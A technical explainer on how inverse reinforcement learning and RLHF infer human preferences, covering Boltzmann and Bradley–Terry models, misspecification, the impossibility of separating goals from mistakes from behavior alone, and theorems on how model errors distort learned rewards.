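# Wrong models of human behavior in inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

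## How AI systems infer what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are machine-learning methods that use people's behavior to estimate what they want. IRL usually works from demonstrations, such as the routes drivers take, while RLHF works from judgments, usually a person's choice between two answers from a language model. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the goal down themselves. Few people could write code that defines a pleasant route or a helpful answer, but most can drive the route or pick the better answer.

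Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both build on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores states, actions or answers by how much someone wants them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy.

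IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring reward from behavior. Rudolf Kálmán posed an early version of the problem in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies IRL to route planning, using trips that Google Maps users took. The system scores road segments by features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, and training adjusts the scores until the routes people took become likely choices. For driving trips worldwide, the resulting routes exactly matched the traveler's own about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-designed score of travel time plus penalties.

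In RLHF, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter might see two drafts and click the one they prefer. Developers use many such clicks to train a reward function, then use that function to train the chatbot. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot. About an hour of this feedback taught the robot to do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for and no human could demonstrate in the robot's body.

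### The human model

A route or a click is evidence about a reward function only if one knows how people with different reward functions would behave. The human model supplies this link: it is the assumed rule that says how likely a person is to act or choose in each way, given their reward function. Statisticians call such a rule a likelihood and write it P(behavior | reward). Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

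P(reward | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward) × P(reward)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before any behavior was observed. Many IRL methods drop the prior and choose the reward function that makes the observed behavior most probable, which still requires the likelihood.

What a learning program infers from a person's behavior can depend heavily on its model of how often people make mistakes. Suppose a driver takes a slow coast road, and the program initially assigns equal probability to two explanations, that the driver likes scenery and that the driver wants to arrive early. Suppose scenery lovers take this road 95% of the time. If the model assumes that hurried drivers take it by mistake 5% of the time, one trip raises the probability that the driver likes scenery to 95%. If the assumed mistake rate is 50%, perhaps because the turn-off to the highway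 has a bad sign, the same trip raises it to only 66%.

The usual choice of human model is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an option rise exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′))

The probability P(a) that a person picks option a, out of all the options open to them, is proportional to exp(β r(a)), where r(a) is the option's reward. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is completely random when β = 0, and that the person always takes the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. An option that is better than another by one unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3. People in this model make mistakes, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less often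 they make it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula for a person who settles for a good enough result on average. Among all the patterns of choice that reach that average, the Boltzmann pattern is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The paper also shows that the same formula can cover both IRL and RLHF. A person who compares two clips chooses from a set of two, while a person who gives a demonstration implicitly chooses from every path they could have taken. The set of possible paths is riskier to work with because nobody observes it. If a program includes a shortcut the driver has never heard of, it will misinterpret the driver's route.

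Limits on computation also shape the human model. Weighing every possible path through a worldwide road network takes too much computation, so the Google Maps system applies Boltzmann-style choice for only a limited number of steps, then assumes the traveler follows the single best path. Its designers chose when to switch partly based on how much computation they had available.

### From Boltzmann choice to a reward gap

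RLHF rests on the special case with two options. Let a rater choose between answers A and B. The Boltzmann formula gives

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) leaves

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

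Turned around, the formula converts choices into rewards:

β(r(A) − r(B)) = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

If raters prefer A 80% of the time and β = 1, the inferred reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 99% majority gives about 4.6. The data determine only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The gap is calculated only from how often raters choose A, since nobody asked them how much better it was. It would be 1.39 whether the 80% found A slightly better or found B intolerable.

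The model also assumes that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute may decide each comparison. They also point out that raters differ in ways that pairwise choices cannot reveal.

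### What RLHF does with the learned reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic pipeline, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT. It has three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training minimized the loss

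loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β fixed at 1. When the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.39 higher, the pair adds 0.22 to the total before averaging; when it scores that answer 1.39 lower, the pair adds 1.61. If 80% of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly ln 4.

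In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the model produced by the first step, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Many papers also write this weight as β, but it is unrelated to the β that describes human rationality. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that strays far from familiar answers can find ones that score well because of errors in that estimate. In this last step, the reward model replaces the human raters on some 31,000 prompts, so any mistakes the second step made about what they want become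 part of what the policy is trained to maximize.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption about the people who made them. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of DPO, also assumes Bradley–Terry. It proves that DPO and RLHF diverge when the starting model leans too strongly toward the answers people reject.

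Language models now get rewards from other sources as well as human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human comparisons along with automatic checks of outcomes, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to open-ended answers.

### Random error and systematic error

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random and independent, so a rater who chose the worse answer this time will probably choose the better one next time. Christiano and colleagues modified this model because real raters make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the better clip is. They assumed that 10% of responses were uniformly random, which caps the predicted probability of a correct choice at 95%. More data can average out random mistakes, whatever their rate. With 100 independent judgments, an observed 80% majority has a standard error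 of four percentage points, and the inferred gap of 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.25. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.025.

Unlike random error, systematic error pushes many judgments the same way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Linda problem, a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

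To test their method, Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer beats the correct one three times out of four. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the biased answer a reward that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. More comparisons at the same ratio would only make that estimate more precise. Changing β changes the size of the gap (halving β doubles it), but under any positive β the answer that most raters choose gets the higher reward. Horter and colleagues therefore let β vary, and lower it for comparisons in which an AI judge suspects a bias. This makes a suspect judgment count for less, but cannot make it count in favor of the other answer.

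*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who has three walking routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. A Boltzmann model that already knows the commuter wants the shortest walk still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats the four detours as unrelated mistakes. In inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is unknown, a program would tend to conclude, wrongly, that the commuter likes route A for its own sake. Habit explains the walks better than either account. The paper's alternative model assumes that people choose a whole policy with some noise and then stick to it, so past detours predict future ones. It predicted the moves of real players in a cooking game far better than the standard model did, though the reward in that experiment was known in advance.

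High ratings from people are weak evidence that a system is free of this kind of error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and that a separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, showed similar preferences. This is good evidence that the model did not overfit to the labelers who trained it, but a bias shared by both groups would still raise its score.

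### Misspecification

A model of human behavior is misspecified when people do not act the way the learner assumes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, represent this with two policies, one for how the person really acts given their reward and one for how the learner assumes they act. In practice, the assumed policy is often the Boltzmann one, while the real one includes biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that all the common human models in IRL, including perfect optimality, are misspecified because the real relation between preferences and behavior is much more complex than any of them. Researchers who use these models do not dispute this. In her 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan said about the idea that people are noisily rational,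 "This is completely wrong. It can be useful".

Collecting more data does not necessarily correct a wrong model of human behavior. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points come from, and more points from the same stretch do not make the line accurate elsewhere. He is more concerned about quantities that nobody observes, such as a reward function. A model trained to match observed choices can do so well and still get the hidden quantity wrong. The Linda comparisons are an extreme case. A Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1.10 in favor of the wrong answer predicts the three-to-one split, so more comparisons of that pair by the same kind of raters would not reveal the mistake.

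## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

If a fixed human model is likely to be wrong, an obvious repair is to treat it as one more unknown and estimate it from behavior, together with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. They call the human model a planner: a function p that takes a person's reward function R and returns a policy, biases included. A person is then a pair (p, R), and an observer sees only the policy π that the pair produces:

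p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the person's complete policy π, so the problem cannot come from a lack of data. The learner can already predict what the person would do in every situation, and only has to split π back into a planner and a reward function.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several reward functions usually fit the same policy, even when the human model is fixed. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change how anyone ranks the options. Some of it disappears when the learner observes an optimal person in enough different environments, but ambiguity about the planner can remain no matter how many environments the learner sees.

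Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. Their proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Consider a man who smokes at every opportunity. He may enjoy smoking and plan well, or he may want to be healthy and be addicted. Both accounts predict the next cigarette. So do three extreme pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate and which fit any policy whatsoever:

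| Planner | Reward function | The smoker, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Each cigarette is exactly what he wants, and he is perfectly rational |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates each cigarette, and always picks what he hates most |

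An AI that maximized the first reward function would have no reason to do anything for him. An AI that maximized the second would keep him supplied with cigarettes, and one that maximized the third would take them away.

Hedging between these possibilities has limited benefit. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that if a program's reward signal may be distorted in any way, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret, whatever policy it follows. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to a learner that knows nothing about the planner.

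The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose an AI decides on each of ten days whether to give the smoker a cigarette. In one world, a day with a cigarette is worth 1 to him and a day without is worth 0. In the mirror world, the values are swapped. He behaves the same way in both, so the AI does too. If it hands out k cigarettes, its regret is 10 − k in the first world and k in the second. These add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. In general, if the AI collects a total of G in the first world, where the best policy would collect M and the worst m, its regret is M − G in that world and G − m in the other. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that. This bound is for the worst case over all reward functions. A learner with grounds for excluding some of them can do better, but Theorem 1 means that those grounds must come from something other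 than behavior.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. This preference might also rule out the theory that a smoker hates cigarettes and reliably does the opposite of what he wants, which sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

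Any planner and reward function that together fit the policy π can be used to compute π, by applying the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as possible, because each adds only a few lines to a program for π. The indifferent planner adds an instruction to ignore the reward function. The greedy planner adds a loop that finds the action with the highest reward, and its reward function runs π and checks whether the action matches.

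Reversed goals can also explain the same behavior. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then applies p. For a reward function R, the two sign changes in (−p, −R) cancel, so this pair produces the same policy as (p, R) and takes only slightly more code. A preference for simplicity therefore does little or nothing to prevent the conclusion that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

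Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages they call "reasonable", in which operations such as flipping a sign add at most a small constant to a program's length. They need this condition because program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every rival pair needs a very long program. The condition is mild, since ordinary programming languages can do each of these operations in a line or two.

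Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent planner is still as simple as before, because it takes no longer to run than π. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of what someone wants and gets wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but don't prove it. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger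 for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants differed on the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. No one has found a simple rule for inferring values from behavior, despite centuries of trying.

All this makes it likely that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behavior itself. If human behavior comes from wants that pass through an imperfect planner, that program might contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt that premise. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that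 evolution shaped for reproduction. The conjecture remains open, but the result about reversed goals does not depend on it.

### Normative assumptions

Separating goals from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Nobody can deduce these beliefs from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

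The ambiguity arises even in an ordinary poker game. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he holds them. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under both. An observer who could see her brain activity might find out whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, but would first have to know which activity represented which.

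Speech is also behavior, and π already includes it, so asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. If the smoker says he wishes he could quit, a learner can believe his words over his actions only by assuming that people are more reliable when they talk about their wants than when they reach for a cigarette. That assumption is sensible for this smoker, but less so for a man telling his doctor how much he drinks, because he may understate the amount.

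RLHF depends on a normative assumption too. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on β(r(A) − r(B)). Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves this product unchanged:

(−β) × [(−r(A)) − (−r(B))] = β(r(A) − r(B))

An 80% majority for A fits raters with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.39 in favor of A. It equally fits raters with β = −1, who tend to pick the answer they want less, and a gap of 1.39 in favor of B. Both versions have the same training loss on every set of comparisons. Developers exclude the second by fixing β at a positive number, and so assume that people choose what they want more often than not.

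That is hard to doubt of raters in general, but it is less safe to assume for every prompt. Most people pick the wrong answer on the Linda problem, so for raters who want correct answers, the effective β on that problem is negative.

A less extreme ambiguity probably matters more in practice. Suppose that raters have a bias b toward some answers, perhaps because they mistake length for quality. With β = 1, their choices then depend on

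[r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)]

and the data determine only differences in the sum r + b. If 80% prefer the longer of two answers, the gap of 1.39 could be all value, all bias or any mixture. Standard reward-model training counts the whole of it as value.

### Doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes

This ambiguity matters when an AI is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. It doesn't matter if the AI only has to do what the person would have done, because every compatible pair predicts the same behavior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, organized the first part of his essay series *Value Learning* (2018–19) around the aim of doing better. His opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes a system that learns what people care about well enough to make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah assumes the learner has unlimited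 computing power and data, including data on what a person would do in any simulated situation, even with false memories of how they got there.

Christiano's essay, which Shah included in the series, explains why even a large amount of data on human behavior is not enough. A perfect model of that behavior takes an AI "exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To improve on a person's decisions, the AI also needs a model of human mistakes, so that it can distinguish the parts of those decisions to keep from the parts to correct.

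In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah adds that any specific model of human mistakes that engineers wrote down would be wrong. This is a judgment about human complexity, and it leaves open how much a small error would matter. The argument also assumes that AI systems need to exceed human performance. Shah defends this assumption on economic grounds, saying that if safe methods stop at the human level, developers will probably use unsafe ones that go further.

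In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans illustrate a wrong model of mistakes with the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a reward of −1, waiting has a reward of 0, and finishing brings an unknown reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

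One program tries to infer R by assuming that Alice acts optimally apart from random mistakes. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she does not care enough about the paper to write it. When she finishes on day nine, the program can only explain her choices as mostly noise, so its estimate of R returns almost to where it began. If the data had ended on day six, the estimate would have remained wrong.

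A second program allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to immediate rewards. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. This program never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

Longer plans make it even harder to detect a wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, so only the last day favors a more accurate model of their goals. Even a model with the right bias may not reveal a person's goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for people who discount hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot recover enough of the reward function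 to identify the best policy for them.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People routinely infer each other's goals, and their conclusions often agree. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. In the comments on his essay, Shah suggests that people may be born expecting others to be fairly good at getting what they want. A commenter proposes that we use our own, similar brains to simulate other people, which would explain why we do worse with people whose minds work very differently from ours. Neither idea has been worked out in detail, but people's success at inferring goals suggests that a usable set of assumptions exists.

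Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a machine needs to infer rewards from behavior. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or hyperbolic discounters, and half of the 12 also made random mistakes. The researchers modeled the planner with a neural network and assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid. They then measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

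| Further assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal: training starts from an optimal planner, then adjusts it to the data | 86.4% |
| Learned first from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

With no further assumption, the inferred rewards were practically worthless, as the theorem suggests. Yet this version predicted behavior best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

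Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact algorithm recovered 98% of the reward and the network about 87%. But the exact algorithm assumed near-optimal behavior, and its score fell to 9% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrators were all simulated, and most were close to optimal, so the helpful assumption of near-optimality was largely true by design. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he would not bet on this method mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He had also come to see the Boltzmann model as a fairly reasonable choice, even though it handles systematic errors poorly.

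Less ambitious goals need weaker assumptions. Christiano accepts that IRL works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He doubts this extends to designing a city or running a company. Shah mentions another option, optimizing less hard. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the one with the highest estimated value, so errors in the estimates affect its choice less.

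An AI might also learn people's assumptions without anyone writing them down. Human writing is full of judgments about what others want and where they go wrong, including judgments about smokers who would like to quit. A system that learned to interpret behavior as people do would not need an explicit planner, and it would avoid the absurd pairs for the same reason people do. It would also tend to learn the mistakes people make about each other.

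## How much a wrong human model distorts the learned reward

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so it matters how fast the error in the learned reward grows with the error in the model. If small model errors caused only small reward errors, researchers could expect to learn better rewards by improving their models. If a small model error could ruin the learned reward, no achievable model would be safe. Hong and colleagues proved that both can happen, under different conditions.

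KL divergence measures the error in the human model by comparing how a person acts with how the learner expects them to act, given the same reward function. It is zero when the two agree. A list of numbers θ, called parameters, describes the reward function; one of them might be the value of reaching a goal. The error in the learned reward is the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

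### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Theorem 2 shows that even a tiny error in the human model can badly distort the learned reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half of the largest possible. Each demonstration is also that person's single most likely action, so the error does not come from the learner recording a slip.

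In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 likes low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 likes high ones. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is correct except that people with θ below 0.001 greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1, making them about a billion times more likely to choose a number in it. The interval is so narrow that they still almost never do, so the KL divergence between the assumed and actual behavior stays tiny. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

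Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. A longer record would also correct the mistake in this example, since nearly all the other numbers would follow the usual pattern for someone who likes low numbers. The construction also needs a continuum of actions. With only k actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/k, so it cannot be vanishingly rare.

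### When a small error stays small

The good news is Theorem 3:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL(true behavior ‖ assumed behavior)

The average covers the situations that the person encounters. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downward at a rate of at least c as θ varies. The log-probability then has one peak and no flat directions.

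When data are plentiful, the bound follows from comparing the assumed model's average log loss at the true and best-fitting parameters. No model's loss can fall below a floor set by how unpredictable the person is. At the true parameters, the assumed model's loss exceeds this floor by exactly the KL divergence, so the best-fitting parameters can lower the loss by at most that amount. Strong log-concavity means that parameters at a distance d from the best fit have a loss at least (c/2)d² above the minimum. For the true parameters, (c/2)d² is therefore at most the KL divergence, which rearranges to the bound.

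With c = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04, so θ is typically off by no more than 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the KL divergence a hundredfold reduces the bound on the error in θ only tenfold. The bound is also looser when c is small.

Hong and colleagues argue that the condition is natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they found a simple navigation task that violates it, in which going up is the best move when θ is low or high, but not in between.

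They tested the relation in two settings. In the first, a simulated person on an 8-by-4 grid could settle for a waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of slipping at each move. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. The learner assumed Boltzmann rationality and had to infer the value of the goal. The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad by watching pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In both settings, the reward error grew with the KL divergence, and small divergences came with small errors.

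Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, then blended increasing amounts of it into a model of a near-optimal pilot. The more human behavior the model contained, the more accurate the inferred reward became. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behavior it had to predict. A developer without data on that behavior might fix one bias and introduce another.

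The experiments cover less than the theorem, since the reward function in each had only one unknown number. Both theorems also assume that a single reward function fits the behavior best, so they don't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A small error in θ does not guarantee good performance either, because in some environments a slight difference in reward can cause a large loss. This rules out any general bound on performance, which is why Hong and colleagues measured error in the parameters.

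### Which errors do the most damage

The learned reward can still be badly wrong if the usual model is far from how real people behave. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In 20 small random environments, a learner watched up to 30 moves and estimated which of 64 reward functions the person had. When it treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they do not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The Boltzmann learner then becomes wrongly confident that the larger reward is not worth much more to them.

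A learner with a roughly correct model of the bias often beat the Boltzmann learner, even when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or confused two forms of short-sightedness. When the learner modeled a bias correctly, the bias could even make the reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whichever one they had, so their behavior conveyed only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats of information about the reward. Short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behavior conveyed 0.70 nats.

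In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved which errors a learner can tolerate. A wrong β does not change how the learned reward ranks policies. The Boltzmann model also leads to the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often, such as a person who errs at random one time in ten. But hardly any model tolerates a wrong discount factor (the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step of delay) or a wrong transition model (a description of where each action leads). Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would still give similar policies.

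*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. It shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition model can put the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, where the two have almost nothing in common.

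For example, a learner might believe that a person's discount factor is 0.98 when it is really 0.99. It considers adding a term to the person's reward function that gives a reward of 980 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.98, the visit is worth 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner predicts the same behavior with or without the term and has no evidence against it. At 0.99, the visit is worth 980 − 990 = −10. If the person's other rewards are around 1, an AI that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would keep them out of cafés. Reducing the error in the discount factor does not solve the problem, because a larger reward and penalty can offset the reduction.

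These results do not contradict Theorem 3. The café term is a flat direction, meaning that changing it alters the reward but not the predicted behavior, so c is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and require a worst-case guarantee. In practice, a learner that favors small or simple rewards would probably not learn a reward with the café term. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one.

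The two teams also measure reward errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward functions, which Skalse and Abate argue can mislead. Doubling every reward moves the function a long way without changing which policy is best. A very small reward function and its exact opposite are close together, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

### Does the guarantee carry over to RLHF?

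Hong and colleagues studied demonstrations and did not apply their theorems to the comparisons used in RLHF. The construction behind Theorem 2 fails for comparisons because a rater choosing between two answers has only two actions. Theorem 3 is also hard to apply to comparisons, but for a different reason.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as accuracy and length, and let Δ be the difference in features between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probability that a rater picks the first is ln σ(θ·Δ). Its matrix of second derivatives is

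−p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

where p is the probability of that choice. This curves only in the direction of Δ and is flat in every other, so with two or more features a single comparison never satisfies the condition. Two equally accurate answers of different lengths, for instance, reveal nothing about how much the rater values accuracy.

Many varied comparisons can repair this, because the bound holds as long as the average loss curves in every direction. But if the longer answer is almost always the more accurate one, the comparisons barely separate the weight on length from the weight on accuracy, so c is small and a slight bias toward length can shift the weights a long way. Lopsided comparisons also help less, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when 99% of raters agree.

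The reward models that developers train are neural networks, which cannot meet the condition. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes its parameters but leaves every reward the same. Several parameter settings therefore fit equally well, but strong log-concavity allows only one best setting. Neural reward models may still be accurate, but Theorem 3 does not guarantee it.

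### Flaws that raters cannot see

Suppose a chatbot writes two versions of a program, one that works and one that looks tidier but silently fails on some inputs. Raters who tested both would pick the working version 80% of the time, but the actual raters only read the code, and 70% pick the flawed version. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the flawed version a higher reward than the working one, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. As in the Linda problem, more data from the same kind of raters would not correct this.

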